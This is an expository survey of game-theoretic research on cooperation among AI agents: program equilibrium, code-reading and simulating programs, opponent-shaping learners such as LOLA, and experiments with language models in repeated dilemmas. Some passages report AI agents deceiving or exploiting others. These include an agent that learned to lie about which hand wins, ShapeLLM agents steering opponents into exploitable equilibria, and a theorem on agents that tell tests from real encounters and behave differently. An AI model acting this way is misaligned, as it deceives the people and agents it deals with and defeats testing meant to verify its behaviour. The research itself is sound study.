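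The submitted functions probably read so little of each other's code because the language models that wrote them took no part once the game was running. SPARC measured how well a language model understands code, but in the game a Python function had to inspect its opponent's source with tools for searching text and parsing syntax. Such a function can look for the word "defect" or check for an exact copy, but it cannot understand a strategy the way the model that wrote the function can. According to the deceptive agent, its Coin Game opponent did inspect its source, but only for a feature that made no difference.

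A further experiment came closer to testing code-reading directly. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with opponents whose code is similar to their own. The two agents in each pair wrote their programs separately, and the programs then played 20 rounds. Over ten runs, the programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of moves, and after a round of mutual cooperation they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. This is an improvement on CliqueBot, which would have defected against anything but an exact copy. But repetition confounds this result too, because the prompt also recommended starting cooperatively and falling back on something like tit-for-tat when the code analysis was inconclusive, and two tit-for-tat programs would have cooperated in every round without any code analysis.

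Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not run the obvious control, which is to play the same matches without giving the functions each other's code. The last round of each match would also be informative. The agents knew from the prompt how many rounds there would be, and nobody can punish a defection in the final round. Selfish players should therefore defect there, and by the same reasoning in the round before, and so on back to the first. So repetition alone cannot make full cooperation an equilibrium, but code-reading can, because a program can detect a planned last-round defection before the match begins. If programs cooperated to the end when they could read each other's code but defected in the last round when they could not, that would be good evidence for the theory.

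### Best responses written as code

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model read the other agent's program only when writing a program in response. A reinforcement-learning agent could respond to another agent much more easily if it could see the other's policy, but that policy is usually a neural network with millions of weights. A network that took all those weights as input would have to be larger still, and its opponent would then have to be larger again to take that network as input. The weights also describe behaviour poorly, because reordering a network's hidden units changes the list of weights without changing what the network does. Lin and colleagues therefore wrote policies as Python code and used a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, to interpret them.

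Their algorithm, Programmatic Iterated Best Response, improves one agent's program at a time while holding the other's fixed:

1. The language model receives the opponent's source code and writes a program in response.
2. The software runs the program. If it crashes, the error message goes back to the model.
3. If it runs, the two programs play several episodes, and the model receives a record of the states, actions and rewards.
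4. A second use of a language model turns this feedback into written suggestions and revises the prompt, and the cycle repeats for a set number of steps.
5. The agents swap roles. At the end, the algorithm returns whichever pair of programs had the highest combined reward at any stage.

Lin and colleagues tried it on three small games in which both players always receive the same payoff. One of them, the Climbing Game, has the following payoffs.

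| | Column plays 0 | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays 0** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row plays 1** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Row plays 2** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best outcome gives each player 11, but a player who aims for it alone may lose 30. The agents reached it immediately, for a combined reward of 22. They also immediately reached the best outcome in a simpler coordination game, for a combined reward of 6. In a third game, the best outcome requires the players to choose different actions, and some matching choices bring a penalty. The agents reached the best outcome there within one update.

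The fourth task was harder. Two agents on a five-by-five grid had to stand next to an item of food and load it together, and they lost reward for taking longer. Individual episodes came close to the best observed score of about 0.554, but the average was unstable and fell in the later stages. The algorithm returned the programs from step 16, when the combined reward was highest.

The players' interests coincide completely in all of these tasks, so the tasks test equilibrium selection and are not social dilemmas. Even as a test of equilibrium selection, the success in the Climbing Game needs some explanation. If one program always plays action 1, the best response is also action 1, so players who only respond to each other's code would stay stuck at 7. The agents must have reached 11 because the model began there, or because it aimed for the best joint outcome instead of just responding to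 the other player's program.

The finished programs also do not read each other. Lin and colleagues state that a policy does not take the opponent's source code as input, and depends on that code only because the model saw it when writing the policy. In the Climbing Game, both final programs play action 0 every time. One includes the comment "I am committing to cooperation. Please match me," addressed to whoever reads the program next.

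This works when the agents' interests coincide, but it would fail in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where the best response to any program that cannot read its opponent's program is to defect. Lin and colleagues present their method as a practical form of program equilibrium, but their programs do not check each other when they play, and that check is what makes cooperation stable in a program equilibrium.

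### Program games played only once

Two studies from 2026 use games that are played only once. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a Prisoner's Dilemma among eight fixed programs, several of them from the 2013 tournament. Each player received 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector received 3 and the cooperator −1. One of the programs, DupocBot, is a version of FairBot that considers only proofs up to a certain length. Searching for the proofs would take far too long, so Duclaux and colleagues proved what each pair of programs would do, with help from language-model agents, and checked the results with the proof checker Lean. Two of the pairings depend on an unsolved problem about proof length, and for these they adopted one answer as a convention.

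Mutual defection was still an equilibrium, but under the replicator dynamics every population that started from a random mixture of programs ended in full cooperation. Sometimes only DupocBot survived. More often it coexisted with an unconditional cooperator and one that cooperates with any program that would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. When two programs were added to the original eight, 97.5 per cent of populations reached full cooperation. With only the original eight, but assuming the opposite answer to the unsolved problem, 95.9 per cent did.

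Code-reading can therefore sustain cooperation without repeated play, at least among programs that experts have chosen. This result is also better supported than the one for Kimi K2's three types, because DupocBot, like FairBot, cannot be exploited. No program, inside or outside the library, can earn more than 2 against it. The result does not show whether a language model would write such a program or whether anyone could run it.

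*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaces Python programs with short strategy documents in plain English, which a language model applies. Glass argues that a sensible entrant in a program game today would submit a program that sends the opponent's code to an AI model and acts on the model's summary, so the program would be just a wrapper.

One player, the dictator, either splits an endowment of 60 equally with a recipient or keeps everything. The language model reads both players' documents and decides what the dictator's document implies. Each pair plays twice, once in each role. Glass measures the value of an amount v as ln(1 + v), so extra money matters less to someone who already has a lot. Over the two decisions, each player earns about 6.87 if both share and 4.11 if both keep everything. If only one shares, the one who shares earns 3.43 and the other 7.55. These payoffs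 have the same order as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but sharing lowers the dictator's payoff by only about 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43, five times as much. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the start of this subject, the ratio was two.

Glass ran a tournament among nine strategies, with Claude Opus 4.6 making the decisions. Mirror, which shares with a recipient if and only if that recipient would share with it, scored highest with 59.06 points. Always sharing scored 48.08, and always keeping came last with 40.43. A strategy that refuses to share with exploiters or with anyone who gives to them finished just behind Mirror. It did at least as well as always keeping did against each of the nine strategies, and better against some. When Glass repeated the decisions with other models, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Opus 4.6 in 79 of 81 cases and Claude Fable 5 in 78.

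Models can evidently apply conditional strategies consistently. But when Mirror meets Mirror, the rule "share if the other would share" allows either both to share or neither to share. For FairBot, Löb's theorem determines the outcome. Here the language model determined it, and both shared. Glass calls this a disposition of the arena rather than a property of any strategy. The three models might all tend towards sharing because they learned from similar text.

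A neutral model also applied every document as written, so players could not depart from what they had written. The rules banned secret handshakes between strategies, and none of the nine documents was written to trick the model that read it, though an author who stood to gain would surely try. Glass calculates that being misread lowers a player's payoff about five times as much as making a mistake in one's own decision as dictator, because a strategy that looks hostile loses the shares other players would have given it. The rankings also depend on the nine entrants, as in any program game, and if everyone always kept the endowment, nobody could gain by being the only one to switch.

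### The writer stays out of sight

In all these experiments, the players could read what had been submitted, whether a Python function or a page of English, but not the language model behind it. The theory does not require anyone to inspect the programmers, so within a single match this does not matter as long as the submitted program determines the action. But it limits what we can learn from the experiments about AI agents that act directly. A Python function binds its author for only one match. Afterwards the model can write a different function, which other players cannot predict from the old code.

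If a language model makes the decisions itself, other agents may be able to question it or find out which company made it, but they probably cannot read its decision procedure. A theorem by Duclaux and colleagues shows why this is a problem. Suppose a player can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent. The opponent's response then cannot depend on the change, so a player who faces cooperation can switch to a defecting program and do better. If both players can make such undetectable replacements, the pure program equilibria have the same outcomes as the pure equilibria of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Testing an agent beforehand does not avoid the problem if the agent can tell the tests from the real encounter and behave differently.

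Cooperation does not always require complete transparency, however. Duclaux and colleagues also gave their eight programs imperfect signals of which opponent they faced, and measured how much of the uncertainty each signal removed. Programs that required 80 per cent confidence before cooperating always ended in mutual defection when a behaviour-based signal removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty, and always in full cooperation when it removed 48 per cent. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency. The signals in these experiments came from comparing eight known programs, and no one has an equivalent for a large neural network. Duclaux and colleagues expect that research on the internal computations of such networks could help supply one.

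## Reciprocity learned in repeated play

Repeated play lets selfish players cooperate without reading each other's code, because each can respond to what the other has already done. It probably produced much of the cooperation in the program games between language models. Learning agents mostly failed to find the cooperative equilibria of repeated games until researchers changed how the agents learn. Language models often cooperate, but for reasons largely unrelated to the theory.

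### The folk theorem

Suppose again that another round follows each one with probability δ. According to the folk theorem, if δ is close enough to 1, some Nash equilibrium produces any combination of average payoffs that the players can reach together and that gives each more than their threat point. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, where the threat point is 1, these combinations include the payoffs from mutual cooperation, from taking turns to defect (1.5 each on average), and from many lopsided arrangements.

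Tit-for-tat sustains cooperation in this game once δ reaches one half, the same threshold as for grim trigger. Cooperating lowers Row's payoff by 1 in the current round. If Column plays tit-for-tat, Row's cooperation also makes Column cooperate in the next round. This raises Row's payoff by 2, but the next round happens only with probability δ. Row should therefore cooperate if 2δ is at least 1.

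The threshold depends on the payoffs. Many experiments use payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 instead. Grim trigger still needs a δ of at least one half, but tit-for-tat needs at least two thirds, because a player who defects once and then returns to cooperating earns 5 and then 0 instead of 3 in both rounds.

Two tit-for-tat players always cooperate with each other, so neither gains by switching strategies, and the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, remark that it is not an equilibrium, because the best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate always. The pair is usually not subgame perfect, however. After one defection, the players take turns defecting, and if δ is above one half in the first game, the injured player would do better to keep cooperating than to retaliate.

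### Why independent learners defect

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained pairs of agents on the first of these games. They subtracted 3 from every payoff, which does not change the incentives, and the figures below add it back. They also discounted payoffs by a factor of 0.96 per round, which is equivalent to a δ of 0.96. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Such policies include tit-for-tat and grim trigger, so the agents could represent cooperative equilibria, and δ was far above the threshold. Yet over 50 runs, pairs of ordinary gradient learners ended up averaging 1.02 points a round, almost exactly the payoff from mutual defection.

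Suppose Column cooperates with probability a after Row has cooperated and with probability b after Row has defected. Cooperating then lowers Row's payoff by 1 in the current round and raises it by 2δ(a − b) in the next. With δ at 0.96, this is worthwhile only if a exceeds b by more than about 0.52. Policies that start from random values seldom respond that strongly, so Row learns to defect. Column learns to defect for the same reason, which pushes a and b towards zero and removes any difference between them.

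Row could escape by becoming more responsive itself, since Column would then learn to cooperate. But an ordinary learner calculates its update as if the other agent's policy were fixed, so the update doesn't account for this benefit.

### Shaping what the other agent learns

Foerster and colleagues' method, LOLA, includes the other agent's next update in the calculation. Suppose for simplicity that each agent has only one adjustable number, x for the first agent and y for the second, and that their expected total payoffs are V₁(x, y) and V₂(x, y). An ordinary learner changes x in proportion to ∂V₁/∂x. A LOLA learner assumes that the second agent is about to take an ordinary learning step,

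Δy = η ∂V₂/∂y,

where η is the step size. It then tries to maximise V₁(x, y + Δy), its payoff after that step. If the step is small, this is approximately

V₁(x, y) + Δy · ∂V₁/∂y.

Both factors in the product depend on x, so the derivative with respect to x has three terms:

∂V₁/∂x + Δy · ∂²V₁/∂x∂y + η (∂²V₂/∂x∂y)(∂V₁/∂y).

The first term is the ordinary, or naive, one. The second, the anticipation term, adjusts x to where the other agent's update will move y. The third, the shaping term, multiplies the effect of x on the other agent's learning step by the value of that step to the first agent. For policies with many parameters, the derivatives become vectors and matrices, but the three terms are the same. Foerster and colleagues left the anticipation term out of their original rule.

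The shaping term is zero in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Column's payoff is 1 + 2p − q, where p and q are the probabilities that Row and Column cooperate, so it falls at the same rate as q rises whatever p Row chooses. Two LOLA learners would still defect. In the repeated game, Row can make its next move depend on Column's last one. If a and b are now the probabilities that Row cooperates after Column cooperates and after Column defects, Column gains from cooperating when 2δ(a − b) exceeds 1. Raising a and lowering b makes Column's next update more cooperative, which benefits Row, so the shaping term pushes Row towards tit-for-tat.

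LOLA pairs earned an average of 1.94 a round. LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81.0 per cent, compared with 20.8 per cent for ordinary learners. When they had to estimate their gradients from sampled games, as most reinforcement-learning agents do, LOLA pairs earned 1.83 a round.

In a separate experiment, Foerster and colleagues paired the two learning rules with each other. The table gives Row's payoff per round.

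| Row's learning rule | Column learns naively | Column uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | 1.01 | 1.46 |
| **LOLA** | 1.72 | 1.96 |

LOLA is the better choice for Row in both columns, so two selfish designers choosing between these rules would both choose LOLA, and their agents would cooperate. A more elaborate version that assumed its opponent used LOLA earned only 1.83 against a LOLA learner. Foerster and colleagues did not test opponents that searched more widely for ways to exploit LOLA.

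When LOLA agents played the Coin Game with access to each other's policy parameters, about 80 per cent of the coins they picked up were their own colour. Competitors would normally keep these parameters private. When the agents instead had to infer each other's policies from behaviour, the share fell to about 60 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from picking up coins indiscriminately.

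### The arrogant tandem riders

Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, constructed a game in which LOLA makes both agents worse off. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite directions and pedal with forces x and y, where a negative number means pedalling backwards. Each tries to minimise a loss:

L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x and L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y.

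The first part is small when the riders' efforts match, and the second rewards each rider for pedalling forwards. Ordinary learners settle where x + y = 1, and their losses then add up to zero. A LOLA rider pushes harder because it expects the other to give way, but the other rider is doing the same. With all three terms and a step size of α, two LOLA riders can settle only where

x + y = (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α).

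For α = 0.1, this is 4/3. The two losses then add up to 2(4/3)² − 2(4/3) = 8/9, or 4/9 per rider, and Letcher and colleagues measured the same value over 300 runs. They call this behaviour arrogant. According to *COLA* (2022), the cause may be LOLA's assumption that the other agent is an ordinary learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA.

Letcher and colleagues' remedy, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), keeps the anticipation term and multiplies the shaping term by a number between 0 and 1. This number shrinks when shaping opposes the other two terms too strongly and near points where the ordinary gradients vanish. They proved that SOS converges to a stable fixed point if it starts nearby and takes small enough steps. In the tandem game, its average loss was zero. In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, it learned tit-for-tat about as often as LOLA did.

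They also tested LookAhead, an older method that has the naive and anticipation terms but no shaping term, and its agents mostly defected. Predicting the other agent's next policy is therefore not enough to produce cooperation in this game, and the shaping term must be responsible for it.

### From small policies to language models

The computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models. Later researchers looked for ways to get the same effect with less computation. In 2022, Lu and colleagues treated the learning process as a game in which each move is a policy update and the reward is the return from an episode. In 2025, Segura and colleagues used this model-free approach in ShapeLLM. Its language-model agents steered opponents into equilibria where the agents could exploit them, so opponent shaping can serve exploitation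 as well as cooperation.

Peysakhovich and Lerer had built reciprocity into their agent by hand. They trained one policy on the agent's own reward and another on both players' rewards, then had the agent switch to the selfish policy whenever its total reward fell below a threshold. This worked well when a partner's defection quickly lowered the agent's reward. But in a version of the video game Pong where each point scored had a small chance of giving the other player a large penalty, defectors could exploit the agent in short games before it detected them.

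Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes only one quantity in an ordinary policy-gradient update. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the agent's average prospects at that point. An ordinary learner makes an action more likely in proportion to its own advantage, A₁. Advantage Alignment uses

A₁ + βδ A₂ × (the discounted sum of agent 1's earlier advantages),

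where A₂ is the other agent's advantage and β sets the strength of the new term. If agent 1 has been doing well, the new term favours actions that help the other agent. If it has been doing badly, the term favours actions that hurt the other agent. Duque and colleagues derived this rule from the assumption that the opponent prefers actions with higher expected value. But the rule is already close to an instruction to reciprocate, so the learner has less to discover than a LOLA learner does.

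Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, adapted it to language models. They first trained several open models with ordinary reinforcement learning on three repeated games: the Prisoner's Dilemma with neutral labels, a game of dividing items, and Trust-and-Split. All the models ended up playing greedily, including those that had been fairly cooperative before training.

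In Trust-and-Split, each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors each round. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10, and the other values each at 1. They exchange messages, then each propose how many coins to take. If both ask for everything, they split the coins and earn 27.5 each on average. If they report their hands honestly and give every coin to the player who values it more, they average 50. After ordinary training, the agents still told the truth about their hands but asked for all the coins.

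Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment to train agents from Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model. When paired with each other, these agents earned 41.6 each. Against greedy agents, they earned 26.2 and their opponents earned 30.0, whereas unconditionally cooperative agents earned 17.5 and their opponents earned 50.6. Without the Advantage Alignment term, training always ended in greedy play.

In a harder test, a new agent went through ordinary self-interested training against a fixed opponent. When the opponent was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to reason briefly, the new agent learned to lie about which hand wins and took a growing share of the value. It learned to cooperate when the opponent was an Advantage Alignment agent, as the theory predicts for an opponent that reciprocates.

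The method is not yet reliable, though. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy equilibria, and all three runs on another model, Olmo3, broke down into malformed output. Training also requires access to the other agent's rewards, so it suits a developer who controls both agents better than it suits rivals.

### How untrained models reciprocate

Language models can reciprocate to some extent without any training on games. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 became mostly cooperative once their opponents cooperated often enough. Llama 3 cooperated in less than 30 per cent of rounds unless its opponent always cooperated. No model combined the traits that make tit-for-tat successful, which are not defecting first,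 retaliating quickly and forgiving readily. But the opponents' moves did not depend on the models' moves, so a selfish player should have defected throughout. The experiment therefore measured the models' dispositions better than their ability to sustain an equilibrium.

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write complete strategies for matches of 1,000 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each style of prompt. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o's cooperative strategies averaged 3.00 a round against each other and 1.55 against aggressive ones. The aggressive strategies averaged 1.81 against each other, so neither type could invade a population of the other.

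Willis and colleagues then simulated selection in populations of 12, repeatedly replacing a random player with a copy of another, chosen with probability proportional to its payoff. The outcome depended heavily on the starting mix. When the three types started in equal numbers, cooperation had an advantage, and GPT-4o's aggressive type took over in 14 per cent of runs. When the aggressive type started with eight of the 12 places, it took over in 66 per cent.

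Reversing each move with a probability of 10 per cent made cooperation harder. With the basic prompt, the payoff when two of Claude's cooperative strategies played each other fell from 2.99 to 2.07. When both strategies retaliate, one accidental defection can lead to a long series of retaliations, and Claude's strategies were evidently poor at ending them.

### When more memory hurts

In theory, access to more past rounds cannot remove a cooperative equilibrium, because players can still use tit-for-tat, which depends only on the last round, and ignore the rest. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of more history on language models by showing them between 0 and 80 past rounds. Seven open models played four games against copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds, with a 99 per cent chance of another round after each one. The experimenters told the models this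 probability and asked them to maximise their long-term reward.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the seven models cooperated between 2.7 and 81.7 per cent of the time without any history. With one past round, all of them cooperated at least 99 per cent of the time. Five stayed at or very near 100 per cent however much history they saw, but Mistral-7B fell to 85.3 per cent with 80 rounds of history, and GPT-OSS-20B fell to 20.6 per cent.

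The damage was greater in the other three games (the public goods game, the trust game and a Traveler's Dilemma). Across all four games, cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 model-game combinations. In the trust game, for example, Gemma-3-12B cooperated 51.2 per cent of the time with two rounds of history and 9.5 per cent with 80.

Liu and colleagues showed that the content of the history mattered more than its length. In the trust game, they replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation, and cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. Reasoning often reduced cooperation. In one game with 80 rounds of history, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100 per cent of the time when it answered at once and 6.9 per cent when it had to reason first. Many reasoning traces contained long reviews of past defections, which may have made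 retaliation easier to justify.

Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on reasoning about the long term in the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, cooperation then rose to at least 95.9 per cent in all four games. In the trust game, it rose from 34.8 to 100 per cent. They take this as evidence that looking ahead protects cooperation. However, 98 per cent of the training examples ended in a cooperative move, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate more.

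### Do models care whether there is a future?

If models cooperate to gain in later rounds, they should cooperate less when the game is likely to end soon. Fontana and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people did this. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) told models that each round had a 1, 10, 20 or 50 per cent chance of being the last. They asked each model 50 times for its first move, and 50 times for its next move after each possible outcome of a round, then reconstructed its whole strategy from the answers.

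The folk theorem does not require cooperation to fall here. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 that Pal and colleagues used, grim trigger is an equilibrium at all four probabilities, though at 50 per cent a player would do just as well by defecting. But fewer cooperative strategies remain stable as the end becomes more likely, and at 50 per cent tit-for-tat is no longer among them. Pal and colleagues therefore expected models to become steadily less forgiving, and perhaps to stop cooperating altogether.

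| Model | Change as the game became more likely to end | Was its strategy an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | None | No |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | None | Yes, at all four probabilities |
| **GPT-4o** | Irregular | Yes, except at 50 per cent |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | Less cooperation at the start and after mutual cooperation | No |
| **GPT-5** | Less cooperation after exploiting the other player and after mutual defection | No |

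Only Gemini and GPT-5 changed in roughly the expected direction, and neither played an equilibrium. Llama played one throughout, but only because it always chose grim trigger. Claude always used Forgiver, which defects only after the other player has exploited it. An opponent that always defects alternately earns 5 and 1 against Forgiver. This averages 3, the same as cooperating, but the 5 comes first, so defecting has a higher expected total if there is any chance that the game will end.

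Pal and colleagues also had the models play each other for ten rounds, with the length announced. GPT-5 defected in the last round of all its games, as a selfish player should, while the other four models cooperated to the end. Their cooperation in the last round cannot have come from calculating its effect on future rounds, because there were none left.

The prediction that players will defect in every round depends on their knowing when the game will end. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes 15-round games in which models cooperated 89 to 95 per cent of the time. An earlier version of the paper compared this rate with that prediction, but the corrected version omits the comparison because the models did not know when the game would end.

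The wording of the prompt had a much larger effect than the chance of another round. With Pal and colleagues' original prompt, which mentioned only "several rounds", all five models mostly cooperated. When they added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini defected almost always. Pal and colleagues had already told the models in the original prompt that their reward was their total points, so the new sentence did not change the game. These three models seem to have associated self-interest with defection, even though a selfish player in a long repeated game can often earn more by cooperating. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may calculate better.

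## Agents that simulate each other before acting

Running a copy of another agent is often easier than analysing its code, as contestants in the 2013 tournament found. Simulation requires no proofs and no agreement on an exact text, and it works even on a program that nobody can interpret.

The natural program for the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is an instant form of tit-for-tat. It runs the opponent's program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the resulting move. But if both players submit it, the first program runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on forever.

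### A small chance of cooperating at once

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) stops this regress with one extra line of code, which makes the program cooperate, with a small probability ε, without simulating its opponent. Otherwise, the program runs its opponent's program and copies the result. Researchers call this program the ε-grounded FairBot.

When two copies meet, each program in the chain stops with probability ε and otherwise starts one more simulation. A player's program therefore sets off k simulations with probability (1 − ε)ᵏε, and the expected number is (1 − ε)/ε. For ε = 0.05, the expected number is 19, and fewer than one chain in 100 reaches 100 simulations. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players always cooperate.

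With the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 used earlier, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates 5 per cent of the time against a program that always defects, earning 0, and defects the rest of the time, earning 1, for an average of 0.95. The defector averages 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.10, well below the 2 it would have earned by cooperating. A smaller ε gives defectors less but takes more computation.

| ε | Expected simulations per player | Payoff against a defector | Defector's payoff |
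|---|---|---|---|
| **0.2** | 4 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| **0.05** | 19 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| **0.001** | 999 | 0.999 | 1.002 |

No other program does better against it. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability q. The ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and the opponent earns

1 + 2[ε + (1 − ε)q] − q = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

If ε is below one half, this rises with q and reaches 2 when q is 1, so two ε-grounded FairBots are in equilibrium. The argument depends on the opponent cooperating as often in the simulation as in the real game. This holds in a program game because the opponent's program receives the same input in both.

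Oesterheld told Filan (2026) in *49*, an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, that the ε-grounded FairBot also cooperates with proof-based programs. A program that looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate if it does can find one easily, because the ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates anyway or copies the other program's action.

Filan objected that the long chain of simulations seems wasteful, since it produces no new information. Oesterheld agreed, and suggested that software could recognise the pattern and draw the length of the chain at random without running the simulations.

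The other objection was that the program, like FairBot, cooperates with unconditional cooperators. Oesterheld was less sure that this is a mistake. A clever opponent might choose at random from a series of programs. The first always cooperates, and each later one cooperates only with players that would cooperate with the one before it. A player that defects against the first program would then lose the cooperation of the second. In an actual tournament, though, Oesterheld would mostly try to exploit unconditional cooperators, because whoever wrote them probably just didn't think very hard.

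The ε-grounded FairBot behaves like tit-for-tat in an imaginary repeated game, with the unconditional cooperation as the first round. Oesterheld showed how to convert other strategies for two-player repeated games into programs in the same way, and proved that the programs keep properties of the original strategies, such as how far an opponent can exploit them. The conversion works only for strategies that respond solely to the opponent's last move. This excludes, for example, win-stay, lose-shift, in which a player repeats its own last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one.

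### Three players and shared randomness

With three players, the chain of simulations can again continue forever. Suppose each program cooperates immediately with probability 0.05 and otherwise simulates both of the others. Each program then starts 1.9 simulations on average, and the process has only about a 5 per cent chance of ending.

Cooper and colleagues give a game in which simulating one opponent at random does not work either. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3 points, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can leave the other two alone or move 3 points from one of them to the other. If players 2 and 3 cooperate and player 1 leaves them alone, everyone earns 6. If player 2 alone defects, it earns 11, which player 1 can reduce only to 8. Player 2 earns less than 6 only if player 3 also defects and player 1 takes 3 points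 from player 2, leaving it with 5. So if player 1 simulates player 3 and sees it defect, player 1 cannot tell whether player 3 is cheating or helping to punish player 2.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving every program the same list of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers that come before the first one below ε, and treats the count as the number of rounds already played. To find out what happened in an earlier round, it runs all the programs on the same list with some numbers removed from the start. The simulations always end, and all the players reconstruct the same imaginary repeated game, including who defected first. Cooper and colleagues prove that these programs satisfy a folk theorem like the one for repeated games.

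Without a shared list, simulation supports fewer outcomes. In an example Oesterheld gave Filan, a player named Alice occasionally defects at random. The other two players each simulate Alice with different random numbers, so one may observe a defection when the other does not. If both are needed to punish Alice, they will often fail to act together. Cooper and colleagues proved that without a shared list, simulation-based programs cannot always reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's folk theorem. They can when each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects of each player's action, as in the three-player game above. Exactly which outcomes are possible in other games is an open question.

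### A simulation that both players watch

The players could also watch a single simulation together. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a hypothetical device that takes both agents' code, simulates their game and shows them the result before they choose. One simulation does not make them cooperate. Only the real agents have watched a simulation, so they know they are real and defect whatever they saw.

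The simulated agents therefore need their own device, which simulates more agents with another device. Each device has a small chance, say 1 per cent, of not running, so that the nesting doesn't go on forever. An agent that has watched several nested simulations then cannot tell whether it is real or in a simulation that others are watching.

Let p be the probability that a device runs, and suppose both agents use grim trigger, so that they cooperate unless they have seen a defection. An agent about to choose is real with probability 1 − p. If it is real, defecting raises its payoff from 2 to 3. If it is in a simulation, the agents watching will defect in turn, so the real agents will earn 1 each instead of 2. An agent that cares only about the real payoff expects 3(1 − p) + p from defecting and 2 from cooperating. It should cooperate if p is at least one half, the same threshold as for δ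 in the repeated game.

Kovarik and colleagues prove that the two settings are equivalent in general, with the deepest simulation corresponding to the first round and the real game to the last. The folk theorem therefore carries over, and so do its bad equilibria. The agents might always defect, or one of them might have to let itself be exploited whenever the number of nested simulations is a multiple of ten. Kovarik and colleagues expect players to use the device only if they all gain by it, since each has to agree to delegate to an agent that the device can simulate. This would rule out results worse than the ordinary game, but some players could still gain much more than others.

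The equivalence also means that a known limit on the number of simulations destroys cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the agents know that the device never goes more than ten levels deep, those that have seen ten nested simulations know they are real and defect. Cooperation then unravels level by level, as it does in a repeated game with a known last round. Every computer has some limit, so cooperation requires the agents to at least be uncertain what it is.

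Such a device seems quite practical for simple tasks. In an example from the paper, Alice and Bob each want to give to a charity if the other does, and authorise a third party to donate up to $100,000 for each of them. They submit programs that read a list of donations from the nested simulations and output a new amount. The programs cannot distinguish the real run from the simulated ones. If the agents instead had to donate from their owners' online bank accounts, the third party would need to build convincing replicas of the banks' systems.

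### Paying to simulate the other side

Often only one side can simulate the other, and doing so costs money. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses this situation with a version of the trust game. Alice can let an AI system from a company called Bobble manage her savings of $100,000. If the system cooperates, she and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If it defects, Bobble takes everything. Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the system in a sandbox and find out what it will do, and then trust it only if it will cooperate.

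| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice simulates** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

In the cooperative equilibrium, both players randomise, because if Alice always simulated and Bobble always cooperated, Alice could save $7,000 by trusting blindly instead. Bobble defects with a probability of 7 per cent, which makes Alice's expected loss from trusting blindly (0.07 × $100,000) equal to the cost of simulating. Alice trusts blindly with a probability of 1/6 and otherwise simulates, so Bobble expects $25,000 from defecting ($150,000/6), the same as from cooperating. Alice earns $16,250 on average and Bobble earns $25,000. Without simulation, Alice would walk out and both would earn nothing.

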